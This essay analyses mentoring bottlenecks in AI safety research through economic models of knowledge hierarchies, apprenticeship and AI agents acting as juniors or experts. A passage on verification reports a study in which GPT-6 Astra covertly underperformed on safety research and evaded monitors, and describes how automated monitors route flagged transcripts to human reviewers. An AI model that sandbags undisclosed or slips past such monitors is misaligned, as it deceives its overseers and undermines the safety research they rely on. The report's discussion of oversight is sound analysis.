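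Courses and shared tools lower the learning cost, c. People MATS interviewed wanted more machine learning bootcamps, and wanted fellows to practise on large shared codebases like those AI companies use. Such training might reduce the time mentors spend on routine coding problems. But coding scores did not predict mentors' ratings, which is some reason to doubt that more coding practice would make fellows much better researchers. Kidd said that fellows with earlier research experience do much better on average, and a short course can provide only a little of that experience.

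A narrower project should make problems more predictable, which means a higher λ. MATS mentors differ a good deal in how narrowly they define projects. In autumn 2026, the mentors of a cybersecurity stream assigned the direction of the project and left the tactics to the fellow, while a biosecurity mentor gave fellows wide latitude to choose their own projects. Both planned to spend about an hour a week with each fellow. The fellow with the open project may have used the hour for harder questions, or got stuck more often between meetings. An hour a week may also just be customary. If so, the hours in the earlier table show what mentors offer, and fellows may need more or less.

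A narrower project, like a narrower agenda, may also be less relevant. The commenter who criticised MATS's choice of mentors warned that people tend to drift from the right problem to an easier one that doesn't matter.

### Adding experts or bypassing them

MATS began running three programmes a year in 2026 to expand its capacity. This lets the same mentors take fellows more often, but only if they are willing to mentor for most of the year. A mentor with two fellows in each ten-week programme would spend sixty hours a year in meetings alone.

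Kidd's preferred remedy is more founders. He argues that they create jobs and train others, and that the field gives them too little status compared with researchers. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, MATS reports that 10% of its alumni from before 2025 have founded AI safety organisations. This figure doesn't measure how many juniors those organisations supervise.

In Garicano's model, a new organisation doesn't by itself add any expert time. It helps when someone had time to supervise but nobody to supervise, such as a senior researcher at a company that had reached its headcount limit. Otherwise the founder has only the hours she could have spent on juniors at her old organisation, minus those she now spends on fundraising and administration. One commenter objected to Kidd's argument on similar grounds, writing that large existing organisations could absorb plenty of people,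 and that a field without a market to correct bad ideas needs founders with very good judgement. Such founders may be the same people the interviewees could not find enough of.

*Industrializing a small field*, an essay from August 2026, proposes bringing in experts from outside the field. It argues that funders mostly wait for applications, and should instead approach senior academics in related fields and pay whole research groups to change direction. Its example is a cryptography paper by Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell. Researchers who study how to verify what AI developers are doing have adopted the paper's framework, but the essay reports no public sign that any AI safety funder had asked Aumann and Lindell to do more. The essay compares its proposal to Vannevar Bush's recruitment of leading academics during the Second World War.

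A research group has the advantage of bringing its own hierarchy. In MATS's autumn 2026 programme, one academic mentor planned to meet fellows for thirty to sixty minutes a week, and expected a postdoctoral researcher or PhD student from his group to give them more feedback about as often. But the essay gives no evidence on how many academics would agree to move, or how long they would need before they could supervise alignment research well. The wartime physicists also had a much clearer test of success than alignment researchers do.

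Boyd Kane has proposed research bounties as a way to reduce the need for mentors. An organisation would publish a question and pay whoever answers it. Anyone could try without first winning a place on a fellowship, and many people could work on the same question at once.

Somebody still has to write the bounty question and judge the answers. Suppose an expert takes two hours to judge each submission and one submission in ten is useful. Each useful result then takes twenty hours of expert time. A fellow who meets a mentor for an hour a week over ten weeks uses ten hours. If every fellow produced one useful result, bounties would save expert time only if more than one submission in five were useful. These numbers are made up, and bounties would do better if someone less expert could discard the weak submissions first.

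People who try for a bounty also have to support themselves while they work, with no guarantee of payment. Software companies use bounties successfully, but they can usually check whether a program works by running it. In alignment research, bounties would suit open problems with a similarly clear test, such as making a method work on a larger network. They would suit conceptual questions much less well, because the experts judging the answers might disagree about which one deserved the money.

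## AI agents as juniors and as experts

A mentor who is short of time could also delegate to AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, such as writing and running the code for an experiment. An agent could do the junior's work, or answer the junior's questions in place of the expert.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) adds AI agents to the version of the theory in which people differ in how much they know. In the model, firms rent computing power and turn it into agents that all have the same knowledge. A human expert can help only as many juniors as she has time for, but any number of computers can use the AI's knowledge at once.

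Autonomous AI can do whatever a person with the same knowledge can do. It can work alone, work as a junior or help others as an expert. Advice-only AI can answer juniors' questions but can't do the work itself, because of technical limits or because regulators forbid it.

In the model, computing power is plentiful compared with human time, so there are always more agents than people can work with. The remaining autonomous agents work alone, and competition sets the rent of every autonomous agent equal to what it would produce alone. Spare advice-only agents have nothing to do, so advice from agents of this kind is free.

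### Who gains from each kind of AI

The effect on pay depends on whether the AI knows as much as a junior or as an expert. The next table uses Ide and Talamàs's formulas and the values from their main example, in which calls take half an hour and all levels of knowledge are equally common. Without AI, people who can solve less than 76% of problems are juniors and the rest are experts. The AI can solve either 42.5% of problems, like a middling junior, or 85%, like a middling expert.

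| Problems a person solves alone | Pay without AI | Autonomous AI, 42.5% | Autonomous AI, 85% | Advice-only AI, 42.5% | Advice-only AI, 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| 50% | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| 90% | 1.14 | 1.65 | 1.03 | 1.09 | 0.94 |
| 100% | 1.58 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.56 | 1.24 |

Autonomous AI with a junior's knowledge hurts the least knowledgeable people. The best experts help AI agents instead of human juniors, because agents are cheaper. A junior who can't solve any problems used to ask someone who could solve 76% of them, and now asks someone who can solve only 53%. Many of the better juniors become experts to replace those who now help agents.

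If autonomous AI has an expert's knowledge, the least knowledgeable juniors can ask an agent for help, and their pay rises. People who know about as much as the AI lose the most. For example, someone who can solve 85% of problems earned 1.00 as an expert before the AI and now earns 0.85, which is also the rent of an agent.

Advice-only AI helps the least knowledgeable more than autonomous AI does, since it doesn't compete with them for work and its advice is free. With the better advice-only AI, anyone who can solve less than about 73% of problems alone can ask it and earn 0.85. The best experts lose because few juniors still need them. But Ide and Talamàs show that total output is higher with autonomous AI, because all the computing power is used. A regulator who restricts AI to giving advice would therefore reduce both inequality and total output.

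### What an expert must know to help AI juniors

An expert who can solve every problem earns 2.00 with either autonomous AI. She supports 3.5 of the weaker agents or 13.3 of the stronger ones, but in both cases she can take only two half-hour calls an hour. The agents' rent equals what they would produce without her, so she keeps the full value of the problems she solves for them.

If an expert can solve a share s of all problems and the agents can solve a share a, she earns

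(1/h) × (s − a) / (1 − a).

The fraction at the end is the share of the agents' exceptions that she can solve. An expert who knows 90% of solutions can solve 83% of the exceptions from agents that know 42.5%, but only a third of those from agents that know 85%. Supporting the stronger agents would earn her 0.67, less than the 0.90 she could earn alone, so she helps human juniors instead. In the example, people need to know at least 70% of solutions before they support the weaker agents, and 95% before they support the stronger ones.

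As AI juniors improve, fewer people know enough to help them. If AI could solve every problem, even the best experts would be worse off. Ide and Talamàs also conclude that if there were more computing power than work to do, everyone who knew less than the AI would become unemployed, and the most knowledgeable people would work only on problems the AI couldn't solve.

These results assume a single scale of knowledge, so anyone who knows more can solve every problem that those who know less can solve. In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) let people be good at different things. In their example, coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers score the reverse. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its average scores in the two skills, so it is low if either skill is weak. A coder or writer working alone has a competence of 1.8, while a team with equal numbers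 of each has a competence of 5. An AI that scored 4 at both tasks would be more competent than any of these people working alone, but less competent than the team.

Adding copies of the same AI wouldn't fill the gaps in its knowledge, since every copy has the same gaps. No firm in Ide and Talamàs's model uses AI in both layers, because an AI expert would know only what its AI juniors knew. A firm could combine different AI models, but only if the weaker one needed much less computing power.

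Imas and colleagues also separate competence from coordination, the ability to work well with others. Greater competence raises output per worker without changing the best size of a firm. If k measures coordination, the best size in their example is

1.75 / (1 − k) − 1.

With their value of 0.75 for coders and writers, a firm should have six people. At 0.95 it should have 34, and above 1 there is no limit. Copies of an AI might eventually coordinate better than people because they can pass on everything they have worked out, but Imas and colleagues think current agents coordinate poorly. They report that OpenAI researchers found it hard to train groups of agents to divide up work, because the agents tended to settle into working independently. Independent agents can still try many approaches to an open problem at once, but they are less suited to a hierarchy, where an agent has to pass on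 a problem with enough context for someone else to solve it.

### The cost of checking routine work

The agents in Ide and Talamàs's model never give a wrong answer. Real AI systems often produce mistakes that look like good work, and a firm that relies on them has to pay someone to check. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* includes this cost in its model of a hierarchy of juniors and experts.

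When AI does the routine work in that model, it attempts the easiest share r of all problems. A junior spends a time v checking each answer. A share e of the answers are wrong, and redoing one takes a time q. For each problem the firm receives per hour, it needs

1 − r + (v + e × q) × r

juniors. Without AI it needs one, so the AI saves juniors' time only if v + e × q is less than 1.

The model also assumes that a junior can check an answer only if she could have solved the problem herself. So the more the AI can do, the more she must know, even though she no longer does that part of the work. The next table shows a firm that receives 100 problems an hour, with the pay scale from the paper's figures. Checking an answer takes 12 minutes, redoing a wrong one takes 54, and a call to an expert takes 15. One in ten AI answers is wrong.

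| Problems the AI attempts | Problems juniors can solve | Juniors | Experts | Juniors per expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 100 | 19.9 | 5.0 |
| 20% | 24% | 86 | 19.1 | 4.5 |
| 40% | 40% | 72 | 15.0 | 4.8 |
| 60% | 60% | 57 | 10.0 | 5.7 |
| 80% | 80% | 43 | 5.0 | 8.6 |

At first, the AI takes over problems that juniors could already solve. The firm needs fewer juniors, but the hard problems still go to experts, so the number of juniors per expert falls. Later, the firm hires juniors who know enough to check more advanced work. These juniors refer fewer problems to experts, so the number of juniors per expert rises. A firm that dismissed experts as soon as it adopted AI could therefore have too few.

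The paper connects this pattern with two studies of employment. Brynjolfsson and co-authors found that early-career employment fell by about 13% after 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI, while senior employment held steady or rose. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that firms that adopted generative AI cut junior employment by 9–10% within six quarters, mostly by hiring less. The declines were largest where AI did the work itself and much smaller where it assisted people. This fits the model, although neither study measured how much time people spent checking.

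Checking works like a second helping cost, which the organisation pays on routine work as well as on exceptions. The following extension is a new calculation. Suppose one person supervises AI juniors, checks every answer they produce and solves every problem they refer to her. The number she can support is

n = 1 / (v × F(z) + h × [1 − F(z)]).

The table compares this with the original formula for fifteen-minute referrals.

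| Exception rate | AI juniors per person, no checking | With six-minute checks | With thirty-minute checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| 5% | 80 | 9.3 | 2.1 |
| 1% | 400 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

Without checking, cutting the exception rate from 20% to 1% raises the number of AI juniors twentyfold. With six-minute checks, it rises by less than a third, and it can never exceed ten. If checking an answer takes longer than handling a referral, better agents reduce the number that one person can supervise, because she gets fewer quick questions and more finished work. (Each AI junior here does an hour of human work per hour. If an agent worked ten times as fast, it would count as ten.)

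An AI that advises juniors also needs checking. When it helps a junior with a problem beyond her own knowledge, she can't judge the answer, so an expert has to. This saves the expert's time only if

v + e × h < h.

If an expert takes 15 minutes to answer a question and 12 to check an AI's answer, and she has to answer the question herself the one time in ten that the AI is wrong, she spends an average of 13.5 minutes per question instead of 15. If checking takes as long as answering, the AI saves her no time.

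People may also stop looking carefully when they rarely find a mistake. The paper cites Bastani and Cachon, who showed that keeping people vigilant can cost more as AI errors become rarer. The model leaves this out and assumes that checkers catch every error. If checkers lost concentration, few problems would reach the experts, just as when juniors are overconfident.

### AI assistants in customer support

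The best evidence on AI advice comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 support workers whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled workers became faster and gave better answers. The most experienced and skilled became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. This fits Ide and Talamàs's prediction that AI that can only give advice helps the least knowledgeable people most.

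Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that customers became less likely to ask for a manager. *The source list*, a third-party summary of the working paper, puts the fall at 25%. If managers handled only these requests and workers' training stayed the same, each manager could support a third more workers.

A fall in customers' requests for a manager is only indirect evidence that the exception rate fell. A customer who asks for a manager may simply be angry, and customers also became more polite when workers had the assistant. A worker who asks a colleague how to solve a technical problem is closer to what the theory means by a referral.

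The gains were largest for relatively rare problems, where workers had less training and experience. An AI assistant can serve thousands of workers at once, so a problem that each worker sees too rarely to learn how to solve may come up for the assistant every day. This is little evidence about open problems, though, because the company probably already knew how to handle most of its rare support requests.

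### How much AI research AI already does

AI companies use their own models as juniors on a large scale. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI R&D work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The estimate is for August 2026, and the share had been below 1% in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). "Leading" means that Claude did most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervised. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

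Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated the work was, so a model graded its own contribution. The estimate also doesn't measure how much time people spent supervising, which one would need to calculate a span of control.

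Google DeepMind's account in October was different. Decrypt's "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet" reported that about 88% of the company's code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of its production code. In late November, however, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs the lab, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the technology's growing capabilities.

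Anthropic's 26% can't be compared with the 12% of Google's code changes that needed no human involvement, because Anthropic counted work as led by Claude even when people supervised it, and rated kinds of research task rather than individual code changes. By both companies' figures, people still direct most of the work.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent between October 2025 and April 2026. People typically made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. People with more expertise in the subject got more work from each instruction. In the theory's terms, such a person has a lower helping cost, so she could keep more agents busy.

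In a typical knowledge hierarchy, juniors decide for themselves until they get stuck. Here, the expert chooses the task before the junior starts, so even agents that never got stuck would need some of her time.

Research organisations also have work that agents don't yet do well. The research group Epoch AI gave six AI models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, concluded that AI could "not yet" automate the group's jobs.

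### AI as an expert on experiments

TasteVal, the test of research taste described earlier, gives evidence that AI can also do part of an expert's work. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the best human expert needed 2.3 times as much computing time as Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, to reach the same result (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Since December 2025, the best models' efficiency by this measure has doubled about every three months, while the quality of their final results, regardless of computing time, has doubled about every 15 months.

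An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including computing, compared with $9,123 for an expert. An organisation trying to solve an open problem could therefore make 32 attempts with the AI for the price of one by an expert.

Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick feedback and a clear measure of success. When they withheld the scoring method and the validation data on four tasks, the efficiency of an older model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the expert's to 0.54 times. The human experts had the scoring method in both comparisons, so 0.54 understates how the model would compare with people under the same conditions. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, but it suggests that the models' advantage depends partly on having a clear test.

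Models were also worse than people at judging whether a result was significant. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the best experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to see whether the result held.

An AI classifier found no entirely new idea in 540 of the models' final submissions or in about 1,600 other experiments from their best runs. Most of the better submissions combined known methods. But people's submissions were similar (72% combined known methods and none had a new component), so the tasks may not have needed new ideas.

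### Evidence from alignment research

TasteVal includes some work on making models resist adversarial prompts, which try to trick a model into misbehaving. But Jaffe and Sherburn don't publish results for individual tasks, so readers can't tell from the test whether AI does better or worse at alignment research than at other AI research. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of the eight tasks. After a refusal like this, people at least know that they need to do the task another way.

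Anthropic has also tested whether Claude can choose the next step in a research project. The test used difficult points in real research sessions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. These sessions were not specifically about alignment, and a choice that matches a person's may still be wrong.

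So the evidence is strongest for experiments with a measurable goal, which are only part of alignment research. This fits with MATS's interviewees expecting Connectors to become more valuable.

### Which problems still reach people

In the invented alignment project described earlier, coding and running the experiments took only 4 of the mentor's 22 hours. If agents took over both stages and never asked her anything, each project would still need 18 hours of her time, so she could support 22% more projects.

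But agents would also help the junior finish sooner. If each project took half as long, the junior would complete two in the time one used to take, and those two projects would need 36 hours of the mentor's time. The mentor could then support 39% fewer juniors, although those juniors would produce more research in total. Better AI juniors could therefore worsen the shortage of human mentors.

The mentor might also need to check the agents' work. There are 80 problems in the coding and running stages, so three minutes on each would use up the four hours she had saved.

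Most of her remaining time would go to choosing questions and interpreting results, where there is often no agreed test. An AI could suggest answers, but she would have to read and judge each one. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* similarly describes validation as a new bottleneck in science when AI agents do research.

### Can people verify the answers?

AI can save an expert a lot of time if its answers are much easier to check than to find. Suppose she needs ten hours to find an answer herself and one hour to check one from an AI. If at least one in ten of the AI's answers is right, checking them until she finds a good one takes no longer on average than doing the work herself. If each check takes five hours, at least half of the answers must be right.

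Checking takes the least effort when a computer can do it, by running a program against a set of tests or verifying each step of a proof written in a formal language. One person can then use many AI juniors, but somebody still has to decide whether the test measures the right thing.

Conceptual questions are harder to check, as they are for research bounties. Judging an argument about a far more capable system may take a person almost as long as writing it. The model of checking assumes that juniors know enough to catch every error, which can't be true once AI works on problems that nobody else can solve.

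A weak check may also give false confidence. If 10% of an AI's answers are wrong and a reviewer catches 80% of the mistakes, about 2% of the answers she accepts are wrong. If she catches only 20%, about 8% are wrong. She has checked every answer in both cases, so nobody could tell the difference by counting checks.

Organisations already use AI to decide what people should look at. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists oversight of its agents among the things the company wanted to track. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's automatic monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and that about 50 of the most urgent go to human reviewers. If each review took an hour, this would be little more than one full-time person's work.

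This is a knowledge hierarchy with AI in its lower layers. It saves a lot of human time, but people see only the cases that the monitors flag as suspicious and urgent. Such a system can miss failures like the one in OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), which found that GPT-6 Astra underperformed on some safety research without disclosing it, and that the company's monitors mostly failed to detect this.

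Missed errors could have lasting effects if AI does the research that shapes its successors. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* quotes an Anthropic report on a possible future in which AI fully takes over this work. The company says it is "least certain about" whether anyone could solve alignment in that case, because rare cases of misalignment could become more frequent and harder to understand with each generation.

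## How juniors become experts

In Garicano's basic model, juniors learn nothing from the answers they get, but in practice people do learn from them. On Epoch AI's podcast, Garicano said that the customer-support workers described earlier seemed to have learned from their AI assistant, because they kept some of the benefit when they worked without it. Experts who answer juniors' questions can therefore also reduce the number of questions they get later.

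### Answering or teaching

Teaching a junior to solve a problem usually takes longer than solving it for her. If an answer takes h hours, a lesson takes τ hours and the problem will come up N times, teaching saves the expert time when

τ < h × N.

Suppose a coding problem comes up every four weeks. The mentor can answer it in fifteen minutes each time or spend an hour teaching the junior to solve it alone. In a ten-week fellowship, the problem comes up at most three times, so answering takes no more than 45 minutes, less than the hour of teaching. In a 48-week working year, it comes up twelve times and answering takes three hours, so teaching is quicker.

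At first, teaching also reduces the number of juniors an expert can support. If juniors refer half of their problems and each answer takes fifteen minutes, she can support eight. If she turns every answer into a half-hour lesson, she can support only four. Suppose that after a year those four refer only 20% of their problems. Answering them takes a fifth of her time, which leaves enough to answer questions from six new juniors. She now supports ten people instead of eight, but only if the four she taught stay.

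A mentor who thinks only about her own time will therefore teach short-term fellows too little. The fellow in the first example would save a later supervisor several hours, but the mentor gets none of that benefit.

### Paying for training with routine work

The economist Gary Becker pointed out that an ordinary firm has little reason to pay to teach skills that are useful elsewhere, because a trained worker can leave for a competitor. Workers could pay for the training themselves, but beginners often have no savings and cannot borrow against what they will learn.

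*Relational Knowledge Transfers* (Garicano and Rayo, 2013) shows how an apprenticeship can get around this. The expert teaches a little at a time, and the novice does the work she already can in return for each lesson. In the model, the expert could teach everything at once, but then the novice would have no reason to stay and work for the expert.

The novice's freedom to leave determines how fast the expert must teach. Suppose she can produce y a year and the interest rate is r. Staying another year costs her y. If the year's training raises her output by g a year from then on, the increase is worth g/r, so she stays only if g is at least r × y. Her output must therefore grow at the interest rate. If training lasts T years, she has to start at a share e^(−rT) of a fully trained person's output. The expert keeps everything she produces during training, which is worth

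T × e^(−rT)

years of a trained person's output at the start. This is greatest when T = 1/r.

At an interest rate of 20%, training lasts five years. The expert begins by giving away enough knowledge for the novice to produce 37% of full output, because a novice who knows nothing can't produce anything in exchange. The novice's output then rises to 45% after one year, 67% after three and 100% after five. The expert gains the equivalent of 1.84 years of full output, whereas a two-year apprenticeship would yield only 1.34 and a ten-year one 1.35.

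The starting share is 1/e, or about 37%, whatever the interest rate. In the published version, *Relational Knowledge Transfers*, Garicano and Rayo (2017) call this the "1/e rule". They conclude that apprenticeships last inefficiently long, and even longer when people are more patient. At an interest rate of 10%, training would take ten years.

The 2013 version also covers an expert who benefits directly from what the novice knows, for instance because the novice asks fewer questions. The expert then gives away more knowledge at the start, and training ends sooner. If the novice will later compete for the same customers, the expert gives away less. So an expert in a knowledge hierarchy has more reason to teach quickly than one who is training a future rival.

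Apprentices also do work that teaches them little. *Training and Effort Dynamics in Apprenticeship* (Fudenberg and Rayo, 2017) cites a 1992 study in which surgical residents averaged 98 hours a week in the hospital and spent about 20 of them on menial tasks. In the paper's model, such work is another thing apprentices give in exchange for training.

### When AI can do the routine work

If AI can review contracts or clean data cheaply, a novice has less to offer in exchange for training. In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo (2025) add this to their model, along with the possibility that AI makes trained people more productive. They define the *expertise leverage ratio* as a fully trained person's output divided by that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above e (about 2.72), apprenticeships last as long as they did before AI and are at least as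 profitable for the expert. If it is below e, the expert has less knowledge left to sell and training becomes shorter. Further advances in AI may then end apprenticeships.

The next table shows a new calculation that applies this idea to the five-year apprenticeship. It assumes that anyone can produce as much as the AI does alone, so an expert can sell only knowledge beyond that level. A trained person produced 100 a year before AI.

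| AI's output alone | Trained person's output with AI | Ratio | Years of training | Expert's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | | 5.0 | 184 |
| 30 | 150 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 276 |
| 75 | 150 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 260 |
| 75 | 110 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 144 |
| 100 | 110 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 48 |

The expert is no worse off whenever the ratio is above e, and sometimes when it is lower. In the third row the ratio is only 2, yet she gains more than she did before AI because trained people have become so much more productive. In the last row, she would lose by recruiting an apprentice if doing so cost her more than 48.

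The table counts everything the apprentice produces, including what the AI could have produced without her. If the expert could have had that output anyway, the most the expert could gain in the second row falls from 276 to 187, barely more than before AI. The condition may therefore be less safe than it looks for an expert who can run as many AI agents as she likes.

Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) reports several remedies Rayo has considered. Trained apprentices could agree to work for lower pay for a while, governments could subsidise training, or universities could teach students enough to be more useful than AI from their first day at work. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, Garicano cites Singapore, which refunds up to 90% of wage costs to firms that provide certified training.

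Alignment fellowships already have something like a subsidy, since fellows receive a stipend rather than pay from their mentor. But mentors still give up research time, partly in return for the fellow's work on a project they care about. If agents can run the experiments, that work is worth less to mentors, who may then prefer agents to fellows unless they also value training for its own sake. Garicano and Rayo did not study fellowships, so this is only an extension of their argument.

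### Are employers training fewer juniors?

The falls in junior employment described earlier are disputed. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) reviews studies that found weaker effects or none. In one, the link between AI and junior hiring weakened once the researchers accounted for working from home, which is common in the same occupations. A German study attributed the decline mainly to the recession. Another, of 110 economies, found that job advertisements fell in occupations more exposed to AI, but not significantly more for juniors than for seniors.

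Rost and Stephany also ran an experiment with managers at 1,435 German firms in mid-2026. They asked each manager to imagine a lasting need for more staff, with the work described, at random, as either standardised or dependent on judgement and context. Managers in the second group were 0.54 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of hiring a junior. This suggests that juniors would keep more of their jobs where their work is less routine, although managers may act differently when filling a real vacancy.

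The same managers expected AI to reduce their hiring over the next two years, more for juniors than for experienced people. Rost and Stephany had predicted that firms would want more experienced people to oversee AI.

Other employers were more optimistic. In a March 2026 survey of about 1,500 executives and senior talent leaders, reported in McKinsey Quarterly, nearly three times as many expected AI to increase entry-level hiring that year as expected a decrease. But a third of employers said AI had already reduced the basic tasks that juniors learn from. A firm could therefore hire as many juniors as before and still produce fewer experts.

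### Who the juniors learn from

Automation can also slow learning by moving juniors to less skilled teachers. In the model in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025), each novice works for one expert and becomes exactly as skilled as that expert. Suppose ten leading experts train four novices each, and automation halves the number of novices each expert needs. The twenty who are displaced find work with experts who are only 80% as skilled. All forty still have jobs, but the next generation's average skill is 10% lower.

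The twenty would pay to stay with the leading experts, but they have no savings and can offer only their work, which is now worth less. The effect reverses if AI saves the leading experts so much supervision time that they take on more novices in total. Ide thinks the early evidence looks more like displacement, but notes that nobody has yet tracked where the affected workers went.

### AI that answers and AI that teaches

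Like human experts, AI tutors can either give the answer or teach. Three recent papers, including *The Capability Transfer* (2026), draw on an experiment by Bastani and co-authors in which students practised with AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) reports that unrestricted access to GPT improved the students' practice but could make them worse at working without it later. A tutor version that withheld solutions and made students do their own working avoided much of this harm. *The Capability Transfer* reports that students' performance while using the tutor still more than doubled.

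*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) studied elite competitive programmers. Among recent entrants who had qualified for a contest that bans AI, those whose practice had shifted more towards AI did better. However, people who had let AI do their thinking probably failed to qualify, so the result is weak evidence of how AI affects the average learner.

An organisation can apply the same principle to real work. *The Capability Transfer* proposes having juniors do some of the work that AI cannot yet do, without help, even though the quality will be lower at first. A research group might ask a junior to interpret an experiment before an agent or a mentor does. The mentor would then have to correct the interpretation, which uses up the time saved by automating routine work.

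### How quickly could a field train mentors?

Like new layers of specialists, new mentors appear only after someone has trained them. The following example uses invented numbers. A field has 100 mentors, each with three trainees. Training takes two years, after which 10% of the trainees become mentors and everyone who mentors takes three new trainees. If n is the number of trainees per mentor and p is the share who become mentors, each round of training multiplies the number of mentors by

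1 + n × p.

The field therefore grows by about 14% a year, to 130 mentors after two years. To match the 25% annual growth that Kidd estimated for AI safety as a whole, almost 19% of trainees would have to become mentors.

| | Mentors after ten years, if none leave | If 10% of mentors leave each year |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 371 | 169 |
| 20% of trainees become mentors | 1,049 | 557 |
| Training takes one year | 1,379 | 619 |
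| Training takes one year, but mentors take half as many trainees | 405 | 163 |

Halving the training time has a slightly larger effect than doubling the share of trainees who become mentors, because new mentors start training others sooner. But this assumes that a trainee who finishes in one year needs only half as many hours of a mentor's time in total. If she needs the same total hours, each mentor can take only half as many trainees, and almost all of the gain disappears. Shorter training also stops helping if too few trainees become mentors. In the example with no departures, a one-year programme does better than a two-year one only if more than 4.7% do.

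Growth also depends on keeping mentors. If 10% of them leave each year, the original field grows by only about 5% a year, and if about 16% leave, it stops growing.

### Can people learn research taste from a mentor?

A junior can reuse the answer to a coding question when the same bug returns. But an open problem only needs to be solved once, so a junior who works on open problems has to learn something more general from her mentor, such as when to give up on an approach.

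Kidd observes that fellows with earlier research experience do better, which fits the idea that people learn research taste through practice. But people who already had good judgement may also have found it easier to get research positions. Ide cites evidence that, in other occupations, where people start work has lasting effects on their earnings and skills. Those studies don't measure research taste, and a good first employer may help someone's career in other ways.

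Slow feedback may help explain why MATS called taste the hardest skill to teach. Suppose an expert with good taste picks approaches that each have a 10% chance of working, and one with poor taste picks approaches that each have a 5% chance. A junior who watches ten attempts by each will see no successes from the first expert 35% of the time and none from the second 60% of the time, so she often can't tell whose judgement to copy. If attempts take a day and have a clear score, she can watch a hundred. This suggests that juniors can learn to design experiments more easily than to choose research questions.

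TasteVal suggests a way to find out whether mentoring improves at least the first of these skills. A fellowship could randomly assign some fellows more time with their mentors and give everyone similar experimental tasks before and after. Judgement on questions with no agreed test would be harder to measure.

In Ide's model, skill improves from one generation to the next because only the most knowledgeable experts teach. Where researchers disagree about who those experts are, juniors may learn their mentors' mistakes along with their insights, and later teach those mistakes to their own trainees.
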